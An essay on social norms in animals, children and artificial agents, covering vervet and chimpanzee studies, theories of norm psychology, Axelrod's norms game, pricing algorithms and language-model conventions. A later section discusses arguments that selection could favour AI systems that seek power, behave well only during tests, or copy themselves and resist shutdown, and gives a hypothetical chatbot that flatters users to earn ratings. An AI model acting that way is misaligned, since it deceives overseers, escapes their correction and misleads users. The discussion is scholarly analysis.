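Part of the disagreement is about the word "norm". If vervets attacked any newcomer that ate the wrong food, this would be a socially maintained pattern of the kind Andrews and colleagues describe, but Jensen and colleagues could still attribute the newcomer's obedience to fear. A better test is to watch bystanders with nothing at stake. If they regularly objected when any animal broke a local custom, fear of retaliation would not explain the objections. Such a finding would count strongly against Jensen and colleagues, who use the same test for children.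 If only animals harmed by a breach ever react, primates may have socially maintained patterns, but they do not have norms in Jensen and colleagues' sense.

### Vervets that changed their diet

In a study published in 2013, Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten tested conformity in wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. They gave four groups trays of corn dyed pink and blue. The pink corn tasted bitter for two groups and the blue corn for the other two, so each group learned to eat one colour. Months later the researchers offered both colours again, without the bitter taste.

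By then there were 27 infants that had never tried either colour, and 26 ate the one their group preferred. Ten males had also moved to a group with the opposite preference. Nine switched to the local colour, although they had learned in their old group that it tasted bad. The exception was a male that had taken the top rank in his new group.

The two colours were now equally good, and the monkeys apparently ate one colour because the other monkeys did. This resembles an unchosen convention, though the experimenters created the original difference. But the experiment doesn't show that any monkey enforced it. A newcomer may eat what the residents eat because it assumes they know what is safe. The top-ranking male might have ignored the local habit because he had no one to fear, or because he paid less attention to what others ate. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need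 to record how residents treat a monkey that eats the colour they avoid.

### Chimpanzees that witnessed a theft

Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, directly tested whether bystanders punish theft. One captive chimpanzee could steal food from another while a third watched. The third could then open a trapdoor to drop the food out of the thief's reach. In other trials, the victim controlled the trapdoor. In a control condition, described in National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*, an experimenter took the food. This control helped to separate anger at a thief from frustration at losing a meal.

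Chimpanzees whose food was stolen punished the thief about 40% of the time if they outranked it, according to Robert Kurzban's commentary *Immoralistic Chimps*. Bystanders did not punish thieves, even when they outranked the thief and the victim was a close relative. An earlier pair of studies suggests that chimpanzees respond to how they lost their food as well as to the loss. Jensen, Call and Tomasello found in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* that chimpanzees retaliated against a thief but did not knock another chimpanzee's food away merely because the outcome was worse for them.

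One objection is that a stolen meal may be too trivial to provoke a bystander, as Scienceline's *Chimpanzee justice* (2012) notes. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) describes an experiment with a much more serious act, in which chimpanzees watched videos of strangers killing an infant. They watched these for longer than videos of aggression between adults, but only one reacted with a display, and the others showed no sign of negative arousal. Chimpanzees react more strongly to real aggression against an infant. Witnesses scream, even if they are unrelated to the infant, and sometimes intervene.

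High-ranking chimpanzees also break up fights between others without taking sides. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) reports that in one group only the two top males did this, while in three other groups high-ranking females did too. Such policing was rare, though it happened more often when the group was unstable, and it may reflect concern for the community. But a high-ranking animal also has its own reasons to want calm, and it can stop a fight without having any view about who broke a rule.

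The clearest candidate for third-party punishment in animals is still the male cleaner fish that chases a female for biting a client fish. Even this male has a stake, because the client may leave before he has finished eating.

So far, the experiments on chimpanzees favour Jensen and colleagues. But humans may punish on others' behalf less readily than they seem to. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews research in which people in Western countries seldom paid to punish on a stranger's behalf when no one was watching. In small-scale societies, people rarely make sacrifices to punish someone unless that person has seriously harmed them or their relatives. People in laboratory games may punish more because they want to impress the experimenters.

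### Children who correct a puppet

Young children do object to violations that don't harm them. In a 2008 study, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds new games with invented names. An adult showed how to play each game and also performed a different action, which she treated as a mistake. A puppet then said it was going to play and performed the mistaken action. In a comparison condition, the puppet performed the same action without saying it was playing.

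The children protested more when the puppet claimed to be playing. Three-year-olds often used the language of rules, such as "This is how it is done!" The games were arbitrary and the puppet's mistake didn't hurt anyone, so fear of retaliation is a poor explanation. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the children cared about the rule itself.

They also describe a later finding that three-year-olds enforced a new rule after merely seeing a confident adult perform the action for her own purposes, without any teaching. In another, three-year-olds enforced game rules only on members of their own group, but objected to anyone who destroyed another person's property. By this age, children seem to treat conventions as binding only on their own group and some moral rules as binding on everyone.

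Heyes offers a simpler explanation. Familiar events are usually pleasant and surprises unpleasant, and the children have also been rewarded for copying what adults do. When a puppet does something different, the child feels uncomfortable and tries to restore the familiar action. The child has learned that "No!" and "must", which Heyes calls "pushy words", change what other people do. In some experiments the child sees one adult do something once, which is little evidence that the group has a rule about it.

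The comparison condition in the 2008 study is a problem for this account. The puppet's action was equally unfamiliar whether or not it claimed to be playing, yet the children protested more when it did. Children's greater tolerance of outsiders is a similar problem. Heyes could reply that children have learned to expect approval for correcting mistakes in games, especially mistakes made by people in their own group. Heyes proposes testing this by making the right and wrong actions equally familiar and varying how often adults have rewarded the child for copying. Until someone runs this test, the evidence shows that young children enforce arbitrary rules, but leaves some doubt about how they think of those rules.

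### Is the capacity for norms itself a product of selection?

Even if children understand rules at three, they may have learned to do so. There are three main accounts of where the ability comes from:

| | What do people inherit genetically? | What do they learn? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sripada and Stich** | A mental system for norms | Which norms their group has |
| **Tomasello** | A general ability to share goals | Norms, through acting with others |
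| **Heyes** | General abilities to learn, with a strong interest in other people | Norms, and how to think about norms |

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed their model in 2006. One part of the system it describes detects signs that a norm exists and infers its content. Another stores the norm, detects violations, and makes people want to comply and to punish offenders. People want to do these things as ends in themselves, as when someone leaves a tip in a restaurant she will never visit again. In support, Sripada and Stich point out that every known society has norms, that norms matter greatly to survival and reproduction, that children grasp them early, and that people follow and enforce them even when doing so leaves them worse off.

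Heyes replies that none of this requires an inherited system for norms. Societies with similar problems may have found similar solutions. Reading is important and becomes automatic, but it is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Early development would be good evidence for an inherited system only if children understood norms before they had enough information to learn about them. Adults give them plenty through smiles, scoldings and casual remarks.

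Heyes also cites evidence that people don't keep norms separate from other regularities. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it wasn't allowed. If a special system learned norms only from signs of approval and disapproval, hearing that a behaviour is common shouldn't have this effect. The result is easier to reconcile with a system that treats common behaviour as a clue to what the rules are.

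In Heyes's account, normative behaviour consists of compliance, enforcement and commentary, which means talk about what people ought to do. A small child shares a toy, gets a hug and shares again. After enough repetition, sharing feels good even without the hug. The child is also friendlier to people who behave in familiar ways than to those who don't, which unintentionally rewards conformity. Many animals learn in these ways. Later, through conversation, children learn that other people expect certain behaviour, and they learn to reason about what is required or forbidden. Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that each generation learns from the last, like literacy.

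Some evidence supports the role of talk. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story, but can find it if they explain the story to an adult. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of conversations with parents and friends about moral questions predicts how their moral reasoning develops. The second finding is weaker support because parents who discuss these questions well also pass on their genes, and thoughtful children may start better conversations.

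A common objection is that if thinking about norms helped our ancestors, selection should have favoured children who needed less instruction, until genes replaced learning. Heyes answers with research on fear. Snakes catch people's attention more readily than flowers do, but people seem to learn to fear either one by the same process. Selection may likewise have made human beings more tolerant of one another and more attentive to faces, voices and approval, without building a separate mechanism for norms. So selection need not have built one, though it could have.

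Tomasello's account lies between these two. He thinks humans evolved an ability to form joint goals, in which each person wants "us" to do something together. Children first feel obliged to do their part in such activities, and later extend this sense of obligation to what "we" do as a group. The ability is inherited and uniquely human, but it serves many purposes besides norms.

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* reviews findings that suggest the gap between apes and children is narrower than this account implies. For example, chimpanzees may refuse to take part in a task if a partner gets a better reward. The main complaint in Heyes (2023), *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, is that researchers have often confirmed predictions of Tomasello's theory but have rarely looked for cases where a rival theory predicts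 something different. Heyes's explanation of the puppet studies also needs to be tested in such cases.

### How much counts as normative?

Monsó and Moore present Heyes with a dilemma. If compliance and enforcement are enough for normativity, many animals with simple minds have it, which Monsó and Moore find improbable. They ask whether even fruit flies would qualify. Female flies that see another female mate with a male of a certain colour come to prefer that colour, and the preference can spread into a local tradition. If commentary is also necessary, the definition excludes every animal without language before anyone has looked at the evidence.

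Heyes accepts that animals without language can be normative. What Heyes calls implicit normativity requires only compliance and enforcement. Explicit normativity also requires commentary, and therefore language. The fruit flies don't qualify on this evidence, because they copy one another without enforcing anything. The vervets would qualify if the newcomers changed their diet because residents rewarded the local choice or punished the other one, whether or not the residents knew they were enforcing a custom.

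This answers the dilemma, but it means calling some very simple creatures normative. That seems acceptable as long as they are called only implicitly normative, since nobody has to conclude that a fish feels obliged. Monsó and Moore's other question is harder. "I don't like what you did" expresses a feeling, whereas "what you did is inappropriate" appeals to a standard meant to hold for everyone. Children can learn the second kind of remark from adults, but someone must have been the first to make one. To explain how that happened, Tomasello can appeal to an inherited sense of "we". Heyes agrees that the account needs to say much more about how language helps children develop normative thinking, but it also has to explain how people began to talk about standards.

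### Selected capacities and unselected content

On all three accounts, people learn most of the content of their norms. Some societies encourage marriage between cousins and others forbid it, and a child adopted from one into the other would learn the adoptive society's rule. In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Kelly and Davis (2017) favour an inherited norm system, which they compare to the capacity for language. Such a capacity would explain why everyone learns some language, but not why a particular child speaks Finnish.

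Genetic selection may still favour some norms over others. Most societies restrict killing and assault and encourage sharing, and people may find such norms easier to learn or care about. But societies differ widely in whom these rules protect and how much help they demand. Boyd and Richerson's model allows for this variety, because people willing to punish can stabilise very different rules.

A capacity can therefore be a product of natural selection even if the norms that people acquire with it are not. For example, the vervets' readiness to eat what their neighbours eat may well have evolved because it protected them from poison, but natural selection had not favoured eating pink corn over blue.

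## Norms in artificial agents through selection and reward

Natural selection may have given vervets their readiness to eat what their neighbours eat. A computer program has no biological ancestors, so any selection that gives it norms must take place in a simulation, during training or in the market for AI systems. Researchers use the word "selection" for all three processes, although they work differently.

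### Three processes called selection

In an evolutionary simulation, a population of simple agents plays a game, and the program copies the strategies of the agents that score well. These strategies become more common, even though no individual agent learns.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. The learning program then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. An agent's behaviour can change completely this way without anyone copying or removing agents.

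Developers and users also select among finished systems. A company may train several versions of a model, release the one that does best in tests and withdraw it if customers prefer something else. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that agents built on language models will evolve culturally because they differ in their underlying models and instructions, later agents inherit features from earlier ones, and people keep those that do their tasks well.

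| | What varies? | What is retained? | Who sets the measure of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying by success** | Strategies in a population | Copies of high-scoring strategies, with small changes | The researcher who writes the payoffs |
| **Reward in training** | What an agent does from one attempt to the next | Changes to the agent's internal numbers | The developer who writes the reward |
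| **Keeping or dropping models** | Models, versions and instructions | Models that stay in use, and designs that later models borrow | Developers, customers and regulators |

A single system can go through more than one of these processes. For example, a firm might train ten pricing programs by reward and keep the most profitable.

### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used copying by success to study how a norm survives when punishing is costly. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), who rebuilt his model for *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, describe how it works. There are 20 agents, each with two inherited traits that range from 0 to 1. Boldness is a willingness to defect, and vengefulness is the probability of punishing a defector. The game proceeds as follows:

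1. An agent gets a chance to defect. It knows the probability, S, that any given agent will see it, which the program picks at random between 0 and 1. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than S.
2. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. An agent that sees the defection may punish it, depending on its vengefulness. Punishment takes 9 points from the defector and costs the punisher 2.
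4. After four rounds, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies. Those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random changes to the traits occur during copying.

If the average vengefulness is V and the chance of being seen is S, a defector can expect to lose 19 × S × V × 9 = 171SV points to punishment. An agent therefore gains by defecting only when 171SV is less than 3. When V is one-half, S must be below about 3.5% for this to happen, so selection quickly reduces boldness.

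But in this game, an agent that ignores a defection always ends up 2 points ahead of one that punishes it, so selection also reduces vengefulness. Once V falls below 3/171, or about 1.8%, defecting raises an agent's score on average even when everyone is watching, so boldness rises again and the norm collapses.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, two runs ended with very high boldness and almost no vengefulness. The other three ended with low boldness and varying levels of vengefulness. Axelrod correctly inferred that the norm would usually collapse in the long run.

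He then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. If an agent saw a defection and did not punish it, any agent that noticed could now take 9 points from it, losing 2 points itself. Each agent's vengefulness was the same toward defectors and toward agents that failed to punish them. This time the norm was firmly established at the end of all five runs. The moralists in Boyd and Richerson's later model resemble these agents because they also punish both offences.

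### Why the rescue is fragile

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which no computer could have done in 1986. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but after many more generations it had usually collapsed.

The norm fails because it suppresses defection so well that agents lose the incentive to punish. When boldness is very low, the only defections left are those that other agents will probably miss, and an agent that fails to punish one will probably go unnoticed too. Suppose every other agent is fully vengeful. Letting a defection pass saves 2 points, but each of 18 agents has a chance S of noticing and imposing a 9-point penalty. The expected loss is 18 × S × 9 = 162S points, so punishing is no longer worthwhile once S is below about 1.2%. If nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect the scores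 and can drift downwards by chance. The next bold agent is then unlikely to be punished.

Galan and Izquierdo found that the outcome also depended on choices that Axelrod had made without much reason to prefer them:

- **Random changes.** When they made these ten times rarer, the norm collapsed much sooner.
- **Penalties for not punishing.** In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain 3 points a round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Dividing both the penalty and its cost by ten made the norm collapse quickly.
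- **The copying rule.** If the program repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the better one, collapse became almost certain in the long run.
- **Temptation.** Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 kept the norm in place in almost every run, because more agents defected and those who failed to punish them were easier to catch.

The last result depends on agents being equally vengeful towards defectors and towards those who fail to punish them. If an agent could punish defectors but not non-punishers, it would keep the payoff it loses by enforcing the metanorm, and *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* finds that selection then erodes the metanorm. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supports Axelrod's results and disputes that the two kinds of punishment must be linked. Axelrod's game still shows that punishing non-punishers can protect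 a norm for a while, but it doesn't show that the protection will last in general.

In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) have since used a model in which agents die and reproduce instead of receiving a score at the end of each generation. A hundred agents eat from a shared supply that slowly renews. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero and reproduces if it rises above 10. Each agent also inherits a "mood", a number that tracks how well things have been going and changes how much the agent eats.

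When the agents only competed for food, they evolved to eat more when their mood was bad, and they used up the supply. In another version, agents could punish others for eating more than the punisher's own inherited limit. Each punishment took 0.6 units of energy from the offender and 0.06 from the punisher. These agents evolved the opposite response, eating less in a bad mood, which had become a sign that others were punishing them.

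### A pointless rule that helped

Agents in these simulations inherit a tendency to punish, whereas agents trained by reinforcement learning have to discover how to do it. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) placed groups of eight agents in a small two-dimensional world, where they earned 4 points for each berry they ate. The berries came in 24 colours, one of them poisonous. The poison reduced the value of later berries to 1 point, but only after a delay of 100 time steps, which made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had caused the harm.

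Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- **No taboo.** Nothing marked an agent that ate the poisonous berry.
- **A useful taboo.** An agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who hit it with the beam received 35 points, a profit of 15 after paying for the beam.
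- **A useful taboo and a pointless one.** Eating one particular harmless berry also marked an agent, with the same consequences.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. In the other two conditions, they first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berries. Agents with both taboos spent less time poisoned than those with only the useful one. Late in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Their groups were also less likely to start punishing unmarked agents again.

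The researchers' explanation is that the pointless rule gave the agents more practice at enforcement. The two taboos look the same to an agent that has not worked out how the poison acts, so enforcing one helps it learn to enforce the other. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the 2022 version of the study, gives the same explanation.

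In the 2020 experiments, groups with the extra rule earned clearly more only in the middle of training, because every successful punishment took 20 points from the group. The extra rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

The agents did not create either taboo, as Köster and colleagues acknowledge. The environment fixed which berries were forbidden, marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. This reward also removes the problem that made Axelrod's norm collapse, because punishing leaves the punisher better off. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can learn to enforce a rule they are given, and that a pointless rule can speed this up. It does not explain why anyone would enforce a rule without a reward. Later studies have mostly examined such questions with language models, which have already learned a good deal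 about rules in training.

### Did pricing algorithms learn to punish?

In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms seemed to create a norm that nobody had given them. The study was for years the best-known evidence that reward alone could lead programs to enforce high prices. Two simulated firms each chose among 15 prices, so there were 225 possible pairs of previous prices. For each pair, each firm's program kept a table entry for every price it might charge next, and it adjusted the entries according to its profits.

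The researchers set off one of the price wars described earlier by waiting until prices had settled and then forcing one program to charge less for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices later returned to their old level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the rival's cut as punishment, as do Anagnou and Salge.

Later tests have cast serious doubt on this reading. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same kind of market. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would charge. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both programs later returned to their earlier behaviour. So far this agreed with the original study. The researchers then switched off learning and examined what each program would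 do in every situation:

- **Price rises.** They forced one program to raise its price, which would help its rival. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, much as it had responded to a cut.
- **Other disturbances.** In 914 pairs, the programs ended up in the same pattern from any starting prices. They would have returned to it whatever had disturbed them, so the return says little about punishment.
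- **Better ways to cheat.** A price cut lasting one period lost money in 92% of pairs, as the original study would suggest. But the best possible departure from the usual pattern raised profits by 17.5% on average.
- **New partners.** When they paired programs from different training runs, most of the price increase disappeared.

In all but one of the pairs, at least one program would have gained from its best way of cheating, even with the price wars. The programs kept prices high because they had never tried the better alternatives during training, not because price wars deterred cheating. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their runs reached an equilibrium at the usual prices, a figure Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute. Programs trained in other ways may therefore be harder to exploit.

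*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that firms using this kind of learning can sustain high prices without punishment, so a regulator who looks only for punishment could miss the problem. But some programs may learn to collude in the stronger sense. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes more advanced algorithms that, in some runs, reached high prices at which each program's strategy was the best response to the other's. These algorithms got there much faster than the older kind.

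The prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment still resemble an unchosen convention. They differed from run to run, and each pair of programs seems to have developed its own way of coordinating, which was of little use with a program from another pair. The prices would also be a social norm if each program kept its price high because of how its rival reacts, but after the 2026 tests the case for that is weak.

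### Language models that inherit advice

A language model can learn a strategy by reading about it as well as by trial and error. Vallinder and Hughes used this in a version of the donor game. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each. In every round, each donor decided how much to give a recipient, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to return the favour. But donors could see what share the recipient had given in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back.

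After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes asked six new agents to read the survivors' strategies and modify this advice to make their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Some early level of generosity may be necessary for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to determine that level. Generosity in the Gemini 1.5 Flash groups sometimes rose and then collapsed, and it declined slightly in all five GPT-4o groups.

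The more successful strategies became quite elaborate. One Claude agent in the tenth generation began by donating 62%, and later gave more to recipients whose recent chain of donors had been generous and less to those who had given little. If enough agents behave like this, stingy agents receive less from others, and this reward for generosity keeps the group generous.

In another version, an agent could give up some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Claude groups punished in only 0.06% of encounters and did somewhat better than before, while the Gemini groups punished in 14% and became much poorer. As in the experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, people or programs that can fine one another may waste their resources.

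Selection only partly explains these changes. A strategy could spread because its users got rich, but the new agents also rewrote what they inherited. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may therefore have pushed the strategies in these directions even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes suggest separating the two effects by placing new agents in a group whose other members stay the same. The three models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from their ranking.

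In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) adapted Axelrod's game for seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent either took a test honestly for about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. The agents then saw and discussed everyone's results, and any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Each agent's instructions included its levels of boldness and vengefulness, such as "5 out of 7".

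The paper reports that in some groups where nearly everyone cheated, the agents punished those who had punished cheating, because they judged that such punishment disrupted order. Elsewhere, cheats retaliated on behalf of other cheats. This behaviour is closer to the reverse of the metanorm described in the paper's summary, which is against failing to punish cheats. It still reflects a norm about punishing, and it illustrates Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including cheating.

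When Horiguchi and colleagues copied the traits of high scorers for 40 generations, boldness and vengefulness circled around middling values. They then replaced the numerical traits with short written descriptions of personality, which the model rephrased from one generation to the next. Some groups soon eliminated cheating, while in another it remained common. These results suggest that similar groups can end up with different norms. But in the first experiments the agents had instructions to be vengeful, so their readiness to punish is hardly surprising.

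### Natural selection or breeding?

In these experiments, a researcher sets the payoffs and a program applies them. Outside the laboratory, no single person decides which AI systems succeed. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will therefore shape them. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring inherit what made the difference. The biologist Richard Lewontin proposed these conditions.
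2. AI systems will meet all three in a competitive economy. They differ, some spread more than others, and developers copy features of those that succeed.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, and the conditions in which it favours altruism are unlikely to hold for advanced AI.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish and to seek power.

Boudry and Friederich accept the first two premises but point out that dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think the third premise is true only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners for a purpose. They think AI is closer to a domesticated species, since people decide which systems to develop, copy and discard.

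AI development also differs from typical natural selection because engineers introduce variations they expect to work, make large changes at once, and borrow ideas from competitors. These differences weaken the comparison with animals that change by small steps and inherit traits only from their parents.

Domesticated animals such as fighting dogs can still be dangerous, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. Competition might also force developers to choose systems they would rather avoid. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid those that crash and regulators impose standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than an aeroplane because it has more uses and is harder to understand.

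This reply refutes the claim that selection automatically leads to selfishness. It is less convincing about which traits breeders will get, since they can select only for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Everyone can see that a plane has crashed, but a model that behaves well only during tests would look to breeders like a good one.

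They consider a selfish system that hides its motives from its developers, and answer that such a system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. This is true of deliberate deception, but selection can preserve a bad trait without any such motive. If a trait helps a model score well and no test detects its harmful effects, developers may keep it by accident, much as plant breeders have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

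*Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model of selection by evaluators. An observer, either a person or another language model, scored each agent on how well its actions and questionnaire answers fitted the current social norms. High scorers survived and produced new agents, which replaced the low scorers. The agents came to fit the norms better even as the norms changed in a direction the designers had set. These agents are clearly domesticated, but the observer rewards anything that it perceives as conformity, whether or not the agent really conforms.

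Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for computing power without human control, blind selection could favour systems that protect themselves and resist being switched off. Such systems would resemble domestic animals that have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich add that even then, highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to chance.

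### Can an AI system have a natural norm?

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about which traits selection will favour. Whether it can give AI systems natural norms is a separate question, and the argument that it can does not depend on selfishness. It has five premises:

1. AI systems, or their actions during training, vary.
2. Some variants have effects that do better by a measure of success.
3. Copying, training or people's choices retain those variants because of these effects.
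4. If a behaviour exists because earlier instances had a certain effect, that effect is its proper function, whatever the agent is made of.
5. The system can have the behaviour and fail to produce the effect.

The first two are hard to deny. The fourth is Millikan's theory, and anyone who rejects it for beavers will reject it here too. The fifth is true of most behaviour. For example, one of Köster and colleagues' agents might aim its beam at a marked agent and miss.

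The third premise fits some cases better than others. It fits copying by success best, because agents with a successful strategy leave more copies of it. It fits training by reward if we count an agent's later actions as reproductions of its earlier ones, which seems reasonable because the agent fires at marked agents now because doing so was rewarded before. In the donor game the premise is only partly true, because the models rewrote their strategies for reasons that may have had little to do with success.

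On Millikan's account, a price war after a price cut has the function of deterring rivals only if the pricing programs kept this response because it had deterred rivals in the past. Looking like a deterrent is not enough. There is evidence that the programs react in the same way to price increases and that cheating is still profitable, which suggests that they did not keep the response for that reason.

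A behaviour that survived because it met a measure of success can have a natural norm even though a designer chose that measure. A natural norm requires only the right history of selection, and breeding can supply one. If shepherds bred only from dogs that gathered sheep well, gathering sheep is what the dogs' herding is for, even though the shepherds knew what they wanted.

A designer can also give something a purpose directly. The first tin opener was for opening tins, although it was not copied from earlier ones. If a programmer writes a rule that a robot must stop at a red line, and nothing selects among alternatives, the standard comes from the programmer's decision. A designer also chooses a reward deliberately, but the behaviour that earns it may be something nobody had in mind.

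An AI system can therefore be subject to two conflicting standards. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give honest advice but trains it on users' ratings, and users rate flattering answers higher. If the chatbot flatters people because flattery earned high ratings, then the function of the flattery is to please them. An honest answer that annoys the user would then meet the company's standard but fall short of the natural one.

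A single history can also support several descriptions of that natural standard, as with the mice that listened for hawks. Köster and colleagues' agents fired at marked agents because this earned them points. We could describe the purpose of the firing as hitting marked agents or as earning those points, and the two always happened together during training. If the researchers stopped awarding the points, an agent that kept hitting marked agents would succeed under the first description and fail under the second.

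Okasha ties functions to populations that have reached a stable equilibrium, and few of these systems clearly have. Ten generations of the donor game are too few to show that a strategy will last, and even the norm in Axelrod's game could look secure for 100 generations before it collapsed. Commercial models may change too quickly for any equilibrium to form. On Okasha's view, the best candidates for natural norms in AI are behaviours that persist through long training under an unchanged reward.

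## Conventions that language models reach by interacting

Groups of language-model agents can settle on a convention within a single experiment, without further training and without anyone copying the successful agents. Each agent responds to a record of its recent encounters. Researchers have mostly studied this with versions of the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli ran with people.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

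The best-known experiment is by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and they played as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random and shows each of them ten letters, in a freshly shuffled order.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
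3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to each agent's record, which covers its last five encounters. Older ones drop out.

The instructions describe a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and ask which letter Player 1 should pick to score as many points as possible. They don't mention a group or that partners change. An agent therefore gains by matching its current partner, but nothing rewards the group for agreeing.

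The researchers tested three of Meta's models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Early pairs rarely chose the same letter. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one became more popular and soon all the agents were using it. Three of the models settled on a letter by about the fifteenth population round, while Llama 2 took longer. In the team's later work, a population round is as many pairings as there are agents. If the same definition applies here, each agent had played about 30 times by the fifteenth round. Llama 3 also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters to choose from.

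### A few rounds by hand

A version with only two names, Q and M, is easier to follow. Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 picked each name after each likely history. With an empty record it picked them about equally often. After a match it repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched names 97.3% of the time. With four agents, a game might begin like this:

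| Pairing | Choices | Scores of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| A meets B | A picks Q, B picks M | −50, −50, 0, 0 |
| C meets D | Both pick M | −50, −50, 100, 100 |
| A meets C | Both pick M | 50, −50, 200, 100 |
| B meets D | B picks Q, D picks M | 50, −100, 200, 50 |
| A meets B | Both pick M | 150, 0, 200, 50 |

When A meets C, A has just played Q against a partner that played M, so it switches to M with 95% probability. C's last choice worked, so it repeats M with 99% probability. B also copies its last partner, which played Q, so B fails to match D. B's record now shows two failures, after which Llama 3.1 picks M 85% of the time.

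Three of the four agents have just matched on M. D will probably try Q next, because its last partner played Q and they failed to match, but its next partner will probably play M. The group is close to a convention, although each agent has responded only to its own record.

### Preferences that appear only in groups

Q and M earn the same points, and Llama 3.1 picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 first choices, which is consistent with having no preference. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3 groups and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Of its 40 groups, 26 chose M, and tossing a fair coin 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

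B's record in the example helps explain the bias. B had played M against Q, then Q against M. An agent with that history picks M 85% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history picks Q only 45% of the time. If the model treated the names alike, the figures would be equal. By their third encounter, agents choose M about 56% of the time on average, and every match on M makes the next one more likely. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training also developed a bias, even between two random strings of characters, so instruction training can't be the only cause.

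Sometimes agents have the preference from the start. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly began with A, and the groups always settled on it. The letter A was salient for these agents, as Grand Central Station was for the people Schelling asked. Copies of one model tend to favour the same options even when they know nothing about each other, so they can coordinate despite Gilbert's objection to salience.

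### How many agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues next filled every agent's record with successful matches on one name. They then replaced some agents with committed ones that always used the other name, and looked for the smallest number that would switch the group to that name.

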